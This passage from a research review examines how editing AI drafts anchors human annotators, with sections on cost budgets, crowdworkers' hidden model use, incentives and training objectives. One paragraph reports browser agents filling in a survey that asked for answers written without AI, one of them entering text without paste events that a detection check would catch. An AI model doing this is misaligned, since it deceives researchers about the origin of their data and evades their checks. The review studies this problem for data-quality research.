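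Participants had no assistant, one assistant or two. The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and gave general feedback of up to 50 words at a time. Participants with two assistants had both models, each in a different role. On the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other dealt with logic and evidence. On the creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice and the other on craft and structure. The researchers randomised which model had which role, and told whichever assistant responded second to build on the earlier feedback.

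GPT-5.2 scored the essays for quality from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two people on a sample of 83 essays. The researchers measured diversity by using a smaller model to extract three to five key points from each essay, then calculating how similar these points were across writers.

| Help | Quality compared with no assistant | Similarity of ideas across writers |
|---|---|---|
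| No assistant | | 0.735 |
| One generalist | +0.33 | 0.748 |
| Two specialists | +0.23 | 0.737 |

Both the single assistant and the pair improved quality, with no significant difference between them (p = .363). Ideas were more alike with one assistant than with none (p = .033), while the pair was almost indistinguishable from no assistant (p = .950). The abstract claims that the pair "preserved greater idea diversity than the single assistant", but the direct comparison misses the usual significance threshold (p = .065). The finding that a single assistant reduces diversity isn't secure either, because the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to the quality results would raise .033 to about .10.

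We can't tell from the experiment whether the number of assistants mattered, because the roles and the mix of models changed with it. One assistant with both roles might have preserved just as much diversity, and two generalists might have preserved none. Participants found the single assistant more helpful and more often felt overwhelmed or confused with two. One participant said that suggestions popping up from ChatGPT and then Claude made them less sure of their direction.

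Diversity across writers also differs from independence from a draft. If a project gave 100 annotators 100 different drafts and each annotator submitted theirs unchanged, the dataset would be diverse, but every answer would be completely anchored. If the same people wrote unaided about when the famine began, their answers might be nearly identical because they all knew the date. Kumar and colleagues' assistants commented on essays instead of supplying drafts, and the researchers did not measure how closely each essay followed the advice its writer received.

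### Choosing among four translations

Translation researchers already build references from several systems' outputs. For *MMTE*, a collection of translated metaphors, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) translated 647 English sentences into Chinese and Italian with Google, Youdao, the open-source Opus-MT and GPT-4o. For each sentence, three native speakers, all linguistics majors, rated the four translations, then selected a good one or edited a weaker one. A panel of expert translators chose the best of the edited versions as the reference.

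Four systems don't always produce four different drafts. For "The scream pierced the night", Google and Youdao gave the same Chinese sentence, with a verb close to "slashed". Opus-MT and GPT-4o also matched each other, with a verb close to "stabbed through". The four Italian versions varied more, with three different verbs.

The scores suggest that annotators often relied on one system. For Chinese translations of sentences without metaphors, Youdao's output had a BLEU score of 57 out of 100 against the finished references, compared with 38 for Google, 29 for GPT-4o and 14 for Opus-MT. Youdao also had the highest human ratings, so choosing its translations was reasonable. But its lead over Google was small in the ratings (4.66 against 4.54 out of 5) and large in shared wording, which would be surprising if annotators had usually blended the four drafts.

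Wang and colleagues collected no from-scratch translations, so nobody can calculate the anchoring gap for these references. Their procedure probably improves quality, because annotators can avoid the worst output and experts make the final choice. It does less to reduce anchoring, because the experts choose among texts that all started from the same four drafts.

### Reviewing only what the drafts agree on

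Another way to use several drafts is to hide the parts where they differ. For grammatical annotation, Berzak and colleagues suggested that people review the choices that several parsers share and fill in the rest from scratch. The two parsers in their study gave the same head and relation for 87% of words, so an annotator using them would annotate the other 13% without a suggestion.

Berzak and colleagues expected this to keep most of the time savings and bring quality close to that of annotation from scratch, but they did not test it. The choices shared by both parsers would still carry some bias. The researchers had trained both parsers on the same annotated sentences, so any peculiarity in those sentences could appear in both outputs and look like independent confirmation.

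Language models have a similar problem. Wan and Kalman attribute part of the high similarity between AI-written plots to training on overlapping datasets. This overlap may also explain why GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other than with people in the vaccination study.

When models share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a claim is correct. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no claims wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the models agree on 86% of claims, and 3.3% of those are wrong. If the correlation is 0.8, they agree on 96%, and 8.5% of those are wrong. The scheme seems to save more work in the second case, because annotators write only 4% of claims from scratch, but an agreed claim is barely more reliable than one from a single model.

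Applying the scheme to free text also requires a definition of agreement. Two good answers rarely share whole sentences, so if agreement meant matching wording, annotators would have to write almost everything from scratch. Embedding similarity can miss real disagreements, since sentences that differ only in a date can score as nearly identical. Comparing claims seems more workable. A person or a model would list the claims in each draft, and a claim would count as agreed only if every draft made it.

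Here are three invented drafts about the famine:

- **A:** The famine began in 1854 when blight killed the potatoes. Nobody could have prevented it.
- **B:** From 1845, blight destroyed Ireland's potato crop. The disaster was unavoidable.
- **C:** Potato blight struck Ireland in 1845. With so many people dependent on one crop, famine was inevitable.

| Claim | A | B | C | What the annotator does |
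|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blight ruined the potatoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviews it |
| Starting year | 1854 | 1845 | 1845 | Writes it from scratch |
| Nobody could have prevented the famine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviews it |
| Food exports continued | | | | Never sees it |

The scheme catches the wrong date. A majority rule would have supplied the right year and saved the annotator from looking it up, but it would also accept any mistake that two of the three drafts shared. The claim that the famine was unavoidable goes to review even under the strict rule. The missing point about exports never comes up because no draft mentions it.

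A project could limit the damage by putting only checkable facts in the review group and having annotators write every interpretation or judgement from scratch, even when all the drafts agree. Before relying on agreement, it could have experts mark the faults in several drafts for each of a sample of prompts and count how often drafts share a fault. It would also need from-scratch answers to those prompts, since experts who read only the drafts may overlook points that all the drafts omit.

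Annotators would still write their own parts around material from the drafts. Someone who has just approved "the disaster was unavoidable" is unlikely to use the remaining space to explain what the government could have done. Asking annotators to write their own parts before they see the agreed claims might reduce this effect, though they would then have to fit the two together.

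## What do the protocols cost, and can warnings or pay replace them?

If an annotator needs 15 minutes to write an answer and 6 to edit a draft, the answer-first protocol takes about three times as long as editing alone. Having a second person answer a tenth of the prompts from scratch adds only a quarter to the editing time. Warnings and bonuses are much cheaper, but there is little evidence that they work. In one small study, a warning barely changed how often people agreed with a model's suggestions, and in a much larger one, a bonus for accuracy didn't help people find errors. Rewarding originality has been more successful at making people's writing varied.

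### How much time editing saves

Projects ask people to edit drafts mainly to save time, but the measured savings are often small. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write a story of 250 to 350 words, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant spent an average of 18.6 minutes writing, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes spent by those without it. The saving was surprisingly small, since 91% of the people with the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. Reading, judging and revising a draft also takes time. The study may understate the saving, though, because the slowest writers were cut off by a limit of 20 minutes, plus 5 more if their story was the wrong length.

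Labelling studies have found even smaller time savings. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had six analysts identify the topics of school improvement plans. Analysts took about 384 seconds per plan without help and 382 with a model's suggestions, although only two people worked under each condition. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the vaccination study, also found that crowdworkers were no faster with GPT-4's suggestions, though they felt more confident.

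Editing probably saves more time when drafts are mostly right and easy to check. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites the Czech parsing study as evidence that correcting a program's output takes less time than annotating from scratch. Editing may also save more time in professional translation than in story writing, because the source text determines most of a translation's content. A project can't safely assume the time savings measured on another task, so it needs to time both editing and working from scratch in a pilot.

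### A budget for 1,000 prompts

Suppose that annotators earn $15 an hour and take 15 minutes to write an answer, 6 minutes to edit a draft, and 4 minutes to review a draft after writing their own answer.

| Plan | Hours | Wages | What the project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing alone | 100 | $1,500 | 1,000 edited answers |
| Editing, plus a second person writing a random 10% from scratch | 100 + 25 = 125 | $1,875 | 1,000 edited answers and 100 independent ones |
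| Answer-first | 250 + 67 = 317 | $4,750 | 1,000 independent answers and 1,000 final ones |

The 100 independent answers are enough to measure the anchoring gap, unless it is small, and to correct averages. They don't reduce the anchoring in the edited answers themselves.

Under the answer-first protocol, annotators spend 250 of the 317 hours writing an independent answer to every prompt. They spend the remaining 67 hours looking at drafts, which is worthwhile only if the drafts improve the final answers. Having one person write and another edit would take 21 minutes per prompt, just 2 more than having the same person do both, but the editor would have no answer of their own to check the draft against.

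Other protocols need fewer extra hours. A half-minute wait before each draft adds about 8 hours, and reading two extra drafts at a minute each adds about 33. Showing only an outline could take nearly as long as writing from scratch, since annotators still write every sentence.

All these comparisons depend heavily on how much faster editing is than writing from scratch. If editing took 90% as long, as in Jo and Raghavan's story task, 1,000 answers would take 225 hours to edit and 250 to write. Saving 25 hours would then be little reason to accept any anchoring.

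The table also counts every hour as equally productive, although Ashktorab's participants found it tiring to answer first and Buçinca's participants rated forcing steps as more complex. Annotators who dislike a protocol may leave, expect higher pay or submit placeholders, and the project has to pay for another 15 minutes of writing for each placeholder it rejects.

### When from-scratch answers come from a model

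The budgets that include from-scratch answers assume that people write them without help, but some annotators secretly use a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often this happens in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT's release from summaries ChatGPT wrote. It attributed between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries to a model, depending on the confidence threshold. Welzel and Vincent cite this estimate. The sample is small, but keystroke logs support the result, since the classifier classified as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

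A month later, in July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform designed for research, and again estimated that about a third of summaries came from a model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a survey in which around one-third of Prolific respondents in summer 2024 reported using models for open-ended questions.

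Apparent model use now differs greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using a model. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The researchers couldn't check who had really used a model, and some MTurk workers may have reported using one while clicking at random. Model use on Prolific may also be higher than 8% for annotation, because people have less reason to use a model for a short opinion survey than for 15 minutes of writing.

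If a project doesn't notice that some of its "from-scratch" answers are model text, it will underestimate anchoring. For example, if 30% of them are model text and are as close to the drafts as the edited answers are, a true anchoring gap of 0.10 will appear to be 0.07. Under the answer-first protocol, an annotator might paste in a chatbot's answer before seeing the project's draft, and the project would pay for 19 minutes of work to get two model texts. Hiring professionals doesn't guarantee independence, as the WMT organisers discovered when their Czech agency's translator edited machine output.

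A project that notices crowdworkers using models may lose data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had seen signs of model use. Among the 44, 56.8% had excluded the affected data, and 13.6% said they had included it without any special treatment.

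The time that exclusion adds depends on the platform. A project that discards 8% of answers needs about 109 to get 100 usable references, and writing them takes 27 hours instead of 25. A project that discards 83.7% needs about 610 answers and 153 hours, which is more time than editing 1,000 drafts takes in total. These figures assume that the project pays for the answers it discards, as Xu and Malkin did.

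### Keeping models out

Asking people not to use a model helps somewhat, if the request is explicit. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues combined a direct request with showing the abstract they were summarizing as an image, so that workers couldn't copy it. Estimated model use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people to use "your own words" had no clear effect. But among summaries that a classifier labeled human-written, those from workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords.

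Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to work without AI and flagged none of them for using it, compared with 8% of those who received no request. The groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to have used a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Blocking pasting also makes the remaining cases harder to detect, because pasting is one of the best signs of model use. The researchers recommend leaving it enabled and recording it.

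Self-reports catch some of the rest, but many people don't admit to using a model. In the 2023 experiment on Prolific, strict checks identified 31 workers as model users, and only 11 of them admitted it. An open-ended question can also help identify model users. When Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

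To measure anchoring, a project should rely more on records of how people worked than on how their answers read. If reviewers discard every answer that resembles model prose, they will also discard independent answers that happen to be close to the draft. The remaining from-scratch answers will be unusually different from the drafts, and the anchoring gap will look too large.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a way to score workers on labelling tasks by the information they add beyond what a model could supply. This discourages workers from submitting a model's labels, but it may give little credit to those who independently agree with the model.

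Browser agents, programs that can fill in a web form on someone's behalf, make detection harder. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them on a survey that asked for answers without AI. Gemini and Claude refused every time, while Perplexity completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. On other versions of the survey, Claude entered text without producing paste events, so a check for pasted text would have missed it, although the absence of ordinary keystrokes was suspicious. A project can't count on agents to refuse, and *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that the problem is getting worse.

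Stricter supervision is possible. Jo and Raghavan required participants to work in full screen and prevented them from switching tabs or pasting text from elsewhere. They also discarded sessions in which people typed with abnormally few pauses and corrections, which could mean they were copying from another screen. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording only as a last resort because it invades privacy. A project could reasonably ask a few trusted writers to produce 100 references under such conditions, but supervising 1,000 answer-first items this closely would be much harder.

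### A warning about anchoring

A warning takes a few seconds to read, so it would be an efficient fix if it worked. Akter and colleagues tested one by telling analysts to be sceptical of a model's suggestions because they might cause anchoring. The six analysts marked which of 13 topics appeared in each section of 12 school improvement plans. Each analyst labelled some plans unaided, some with suggestions, and some with suggestions and the warning.

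| Help | Agreement with the model | Words read per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 74 |
| Suggestions | 73.4% | 71 |
| Suggestions with a warning | 71.4% | 90 |

Suggestions raised the analysts' agreement with the model by almost 19 percentage points, and the warning reduced it by only 2. The analysts also worked faster with the warning, though checking the suggestions more carefully would probably have slowed them down. Practice could explain the faster pace, because they always did the plans with the warning last.

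The paper also reports that neither the suggestions nor the warning significantly changed how often analysts assigned any topic. This is consistent with the rise in agreement. If an analyst moves the label "Attendance" from one section to another to match the model's suggestion, agreement with the model rises while the topic's frequency stays the same, so the frequencies can't rule out anchoring.

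Before this task, pairs of analysts had compiled their own topic lists from another set of plans. By the researchers' count, the unaided pair shared 4 of their 15 topics with the model's list. The pair with suggestions shared 3 of 8, and the pair with suggestions and a warning shared 7 of 11. Each group had only two people, so these differences could reflect who was in each group, but they give no sign that the warning worked.

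A study of six analysts can't show that warnings never help, and this warning was general. It told people that suggestions might influence them, but not which ones were wrong or what a better label would be. A notice such as "check every date against the source" might work better because it gives annotators something specific to do. The study is still a reason to test any warning before relying on it. A project could show the warning on a random half of its items and compare how closely the edited texts in each half match their drafts, at almost no extra cost.

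### Paying people to find errors

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger test of pay and workload with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, with a statement such as "the 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as those from business travel.) The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control which were wrong. They randomly varied three things:

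- Some people had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

The results come from the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

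People who had to enter the right value rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but it did not differ in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics. The abstract emphasises the missed errors, but avoiding false alarms matters just as much for data quality.

The effect on missed errors still matters for anyone collecting edited drafts, because fixing a doubtful sentence means rewriting it, and an annotator can avoid that work by ignoring the sentence. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. For prose, some annotators could mark doubtful sentences and others could rewrite them. The experiment didn't test this division of labour, and the second group would also need time to read each draft.

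The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure of performance. It may have been too small, or people may have doubted that they would finish in the top tenth. Averaged over everyone eligible, it cost about 4% of the basic pay for the task, so a project would lose little by trying it.

Beck and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people were already trying and some errors were too hard to catch. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about what counted as a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

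Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start also made no difference to later performance. If people noticed those errors, even direct experience of an unreliable system didn't make them more careful, which is another reason to doubt that a written warning would. But many may not have noticed, and the experiment had no condition without suggestions, so it can't measure how much the suggestions changed people's judgements.

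People's existing attitudes mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more right ones. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work. A project could survey annotators cheaply and assign sceptics to review difficult drafts. Hiring only sceptics would be riskier for open-ended writing, since what they write may also differ from what other people write.

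### Paying for originality

Jo and Raghavan tested incentives in open writing. Besides the 200 people who wrote stories, 400 wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In both tasks, half the participants had an AI assistant. The researchers told some participants that they were competing against thousands of entries and would earn a bonus for originality. The others had to imagine they wanted a good grade, and their bonus depended on a standard of technical quality.

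Among people with the assistant, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied camera pitches than those rewarded for quality on 6 of 7 embedding-based measures. They also copied less, with a median of 67% of the three-word sequences in each pitch coming from the assistant, compared with 87% for the quality reward. For stories, most of the differences in variety went the same way but weren't significant. People with the assistant still wrote less varied texts than people without it, even when both groups had a reason to be original.

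People rewarded for originality still used the assistant. In the pitch task, they put barely any more effort into prompting it, so much of the added variety probably came from their own edits. A language model scored their pitches somewhat lower on technical quality, but the pitches were also more varied than others of the same quality, so worse writing doesn't fully explain the added variety.

It isn't clear how much of the effect was due to money, because everyone could earn a bonus and the groups differed in both their instructions and what earned the bonus. Being told to "stand out" might have been enough by itself. If so, an annotation project could change its guideline without changing its pay. A test that varied the instructions and the bonus criteria separately would show whether that works.

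The researchers rewarded people for differing from others who had the same task, not from a draft. In most annotation projects, only one or two people answer each prompt, so there are few answers to compare. A bonus for originality could also lead annotators to change correct facts or ignore a required format. It makes more sense for fiction, opinion and personal writing than for questions with a right answer.

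### Why pay may work better for style than for errors

People writing a story or a pitch can replace a sentence in many acceptable ways, and almost anyone can think of one. Someone who wants to sound less like the assistant can delete a paragraph and write their own, so extra effort produces more of what the bonus rewards.

Finding an error is different because the annotator first has to recognise that something is wrong. An annotator who doesn't understand a reporting rule can spend another minute on the table and still accept the wrong figure. More effort can also make people see errors that aren't there. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task caught more wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

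This explanation fits the two experiments, but they don't establish it, because they used different tasks, bonuses and outcomes, and neither compared style with error-finding. There is also evidence that pay can improve accuracy. Jo and Raghavan cite a 2025 study by Holstein and colleagues in which changed incentives substantially reduced overreliance in decision-making.

Pay may therefore help annotators catch errors that extra effort reliably reveals. In the famine example, a bonus for accuracy could persuade an annotator to look up the year. It is less likely to make them question "Nobody could have prevented it" if they have never heard about the food exports. A project that pays for accuracy should also give annotators the sources and training they need to recognise errors.

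## Does less anchored data train a better model?

Whether less anchored data trains a better model depends on how the developer uses it. A model that learns by imitation will also learn from any phrases left over from the draft, so an independent answer should be the better example if the annotator can write one as good as the edited draft. For preference pairs, an edited draft is often better to pair with the original than an independent answer, because it differs from the original in fewer irrelevant ways. The evidence for this comes mostly from models revising other models' text, from translation and from older labelling tasks. A direct test with annotators and a current language model is hard to find.

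### What imitation does with leftover text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer makes the target text y′ more probable by minimising this loss:

loss = −[log π(first token | x) + log π(second token | x, first token) + …]

Here x is the prompt and π is the probability the model gives to each token of y′.

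The loss gives the same weight to a word the annotator chose as to one they overlooked. In the famine example, the hurried annotator corrected the year to 1845 but left the doubtful sentence "Nobody could have prevented it." If each word and full stop is one token, the loss has 17 terms, of which one rewards the corrected date and six reward the doubtful sentence.

The terms don't all have the same effect, because training pushes harder on less probable tokens. The push on a token's score is one minus its current probability, so it is 0.1 for a token at 0.9 and 0.8 for a token at 0.2. If the draft came from the model being trained, the words left over from it are already probable and mostly reinforce the model's existing habits. Words left over from another model's draft can introduce new habits.

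Unchanged text can still dominate what a model learns. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on human edits to revise responses. In a substantial fraction of cases, it returned the response unchanged. The suggested cause is that people's edits preserve most of the early tokens, so copying the original keeps the loss low on most of the text. A chatbot trained on edited responses sees only the prompt and has no draft to copy, but most of its training text is also unchanged from the drafts.

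One remedy is to train only on the words the annotator replaced. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) does this by rewarding the replacement for a faulty passage, given the text before it. The unchanged text serves only as context. However, this means the model learns nothing from the sentences an annotator read carefully and approved.

### What preference pairs do with it

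Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both the edited answer y′ and the draft y. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(z), with z = β × [log(π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)) − log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The loss falls when the edited answer gains probability relative to the draft.

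The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If two answers start with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel in the subtraction. Suppose the annotator had missed the wrong date and rewritten only the closing sentence. Both answers would begin with the same 11 tokens, including "1854", and the loss would be the same whatever probability the model gave that date. Training on this pair would correct or reinforce the error only through side effects of other changes.

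Words that stay the same after the first edit cancel only approximately, because the text before them differs. In the actual light edit, "Nobody could have prevented it" follows 1845 in one answer and 1854 in the other. The model probably gives the sentence almost the same probability in both places, so the pair provides almost no information about that sentence.

Pairing the draft with the annotator's independent answer contrasts the doubtful sentence with the one about food exports, but it also contrasts "killed" with "ruined" and "when" with "after", which have nothing to do with quality. And if annotators usually write shorter answers than the model, the model can reduce its loss by writing less.

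| Training data | Date | "Nobody could have prevented it" | Irrelevant wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the light edit | Learns 1845 | Learns to write it | Learns the draft's |
| Prefer the light edit to the draft | Learns 1845 over 1854 | Almost no signal | Almost no signal |
| Imitate the independent answer | Learns 1845 | Learns the sentence on exports instead | Learns the annotator's |
| Prefer the independent answer to the draft | Learns 1845 over 1854 | Learns the sentence on exports over it | Learns the annotator's over the draft's |

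Another weakness of DPO is that it controls only how likely the two answers are relative to each other. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct date, "1845", from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "1854" from 0.5 to 0.25. The loss would be the same if training instead lowered "1845" to 0.1 and "1854" to 0.0625, because the ratio would still change by a factor of four. The correct date would then be less likely than before training. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that DPO can lose accuracy when the two answers differ by only a few edits, and describes a variant called Smaug that adds a term to keep likelihoods high. So a developer who trains on light edits has to choose the objective with some care.

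### Revising an answer or starting again

The experiment that best separates these effects used no human annotators. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-turbo to improve on a weaker model's answers to 32,000 prompts. The weaker model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one dataset, GPT-4-turbo revised each answer with as few changes as possible. In another, it answered the same prompts without seeing the weaker model's answers, much like a person writing a from-scratch reference. Both datasets used the original answer as the rejected one.

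The researchers trained the weaker model on each dataset using several methods, including APO-zero, a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The table shows the change in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored about 41% on these questions before this training.

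| Preferred answer | Training method | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Imitation | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| Revision | DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Revision | APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Independent | Imitation | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| Independent | DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 |
| Independent | APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 |

Independent answers worked better for imitation, and revisions worked better for preference pairs, where independent answers made the model worse. This is roughly what we would expect from the loss functions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that in contrastive training a model learns from any difference between two answers, and that most of the differences in a revision are improvements.

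It is less clear that revisions are better overall. Their best result beat the best result for independent answers by 5.2 points on the June questions but only 0.9 on the August ones. On a third test, in which a model judged chat answers, imitating independent answers gained 6.99 points and APO-zero on revisions gained 5.08. The figures in the table come from the best of 18 checkpoints, which favours erratic training runs. Averaged over all the checkpoints, APO-zero on revisions gained 2.93 points on the June questions. The June result for imitating revisions may be a copying error, because it and its standard deviation are identical to those listed for a different dataset.

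GPT-4-turbo also revised more thoroughly than a hurried annotator would. Its revisions shared 43% of their vocabulary with the original answers, compared with 24% for its independent answers. Close pairs work well when the reviser has fixed most of the faults, but the experiment didn't test revisions that leave serious ones.

The same caution applies to *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a score for preference pairs. A pair scores well if a reward model (a model that rates answers) rates one answer much higher than the other while the two texts stay close in wording and in probability. A one-word correction of the date could score very well, since its only change is an improvement. The independent answer about food exports makes more improvements but spreads them over nine edits. The score measures how useful the differences between two answers are, so it doesn't count errors that both answers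 share.

### Marking faults instead of fixing them

An annotator can also direct a revision without writing any of it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons such as "it's too wordy". The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version and the one before it formed a preference pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

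Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players.

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully revised answers | 1377 |
| Ordinary pairs of two sampled answers | 1465 |
| First revision preferred to the original | 1525 |
| Full revision preferred to the original | 1612 |
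| Each revision preferred to the one before | 1634 |

The model trained on stepwise revisions leads the model trained on ordinary pairs by 169 points, so it should win about 73% of direct comparisons. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the lead is probably real but could be small. Its lead over the model trained on full revisions is only 22 points, which would mean winning about 53% of comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

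Annotators took 455 seconds to highlight and compare two answers, slightly longer than the 419 seconds they took to compare them without highlighting. In both cases, they spent much of that time reading the answers.

Imitating the revised answers didn't improve the model at all, although 277 examples is a small dataset. The gains came from contrasting the answers. DPO sometimes failed completely on the stepwise pairs, so the researchers used an objective from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues for all the revision data. They used DPO for the ordinary pairs, and the models that learned from revisions had first gone through the imitation stage, so the models being compared differed in training method as well as data.

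In terms of anchoring, this design is extreme because the model writes every word of the final text. It can work well for removing faults that annotators notice. CH-Wang and colleagues' checklist included "it's too one-sided and misses other perspectives", so an annotator who knew about the food exports could have flagged the famine draft. Their study had no group that wrote its own answers, so it shows that targeted revisions beat ordinary comparisons but doesn't show whether they beat independent writing.

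### When the edited drafts come from an older model

Developers replace their models often, but they can't afford to have people edit a new set of drafts each time. In *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon studied the effects of training a new translation model on edits to an older system's output. They trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on data that included about 24,000 edited translations from English to Hindi and 10,000 from English to Turkish.

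The Hindi edits were closer to the old system's drafts than to the new model's translations. Their mean TER was 0.426 against the old drafts and 0.517 against the new translations. The edit was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and to the new translation in 23.7%, and the rest were ties.

Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the edits carry the old system's wording, and that the new model already translates better in most respects. If so, imitating the edits would make it worse in some ways, and DPO could do the same by making an inferior text more likely. Their own objective, StalePO, combines three parts:

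- It tends to lower the likelihood of both the edit and the old draft, and lowers the draft's more.
- It adds a penalty if the new model's own original translation becomes less likely.
- It limits how far the model's predictions can change at each token.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked 5,000 test translations on seven aspects of quality, including style, fluency and accuracy. The main measure was the share of translations that passed all seven checks. The table gives changes from the untrained model for Hindi, in percentage points.

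| Training method | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the edits | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| StalePO without the limit at each token | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
| StalePO, checked by professional translators | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

The translators checked a subset of 2,000 segments, and their overall result agrees with the model's. For Turkish, where the original translations were already better, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2, but no human check supports those figures.

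The gain in Hindi came with a loss of accuracy. The researchers say that the model oversimplified some translations, but according to the human check, most of the loss came from minor cases of untranslated text. Imitating the edits was the only method in the table that improved accuracy. A team that cares most about correct content might therefore choose it, even though it looks weakest in the first column.

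The paper's claim that only the full combination of parts works is a little too strong, since two of the three parts gave half the gain. Each method's results also come from a single training run, so the paper's small error margins don't show how much another run would differ.

StalePO is good evidence that edited text can lose its value as models improve, but it doesn't show that less anchored text would have trained a better model. The researchers had no from-scratch translations to train on or to compare with the edits. They reason that translations made independently of the old system would be about equally far from both systems, but unaided translators might choose formal Hindi words, as the old system did, where the company's style guide asks for everyday loanwords. Their translations would then be closer to the old system without any anchoring.

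The researchers also filtered the Hindi data, keeping only edits that made the style more conversational or fixed punctuation. This probably excluded many drafts that editors had barely changed. The paper doesn't report how often the edits pass the seven checks, so the main evidence that the new model had surpassed them is that it gained little from imitating them.

References written from scratch don't preserve an old system's phrasing, which helps if a project expects to reuse its data for several generations of models. But a new model can outperform unaided writers as well as the old system, and the writers' answers are then no better as training targets than edited drafts.

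### Two older comparisons of collection methods

Before chatbots, two teams collected data in more and less anchored ways and trained systems on each kind. *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation* (Green, Wang and colleagues, 2014) compared an interactive tool with ordinary editing, in which the text box already contained the machine's translation. With the interactive tool, translators typed into an empty box while the tool suggested the next phrase and showed a full translation in grey, which it updated to fit what they had written. They could insert the whole translation with one key, so the draft was still visible but no longer the default.

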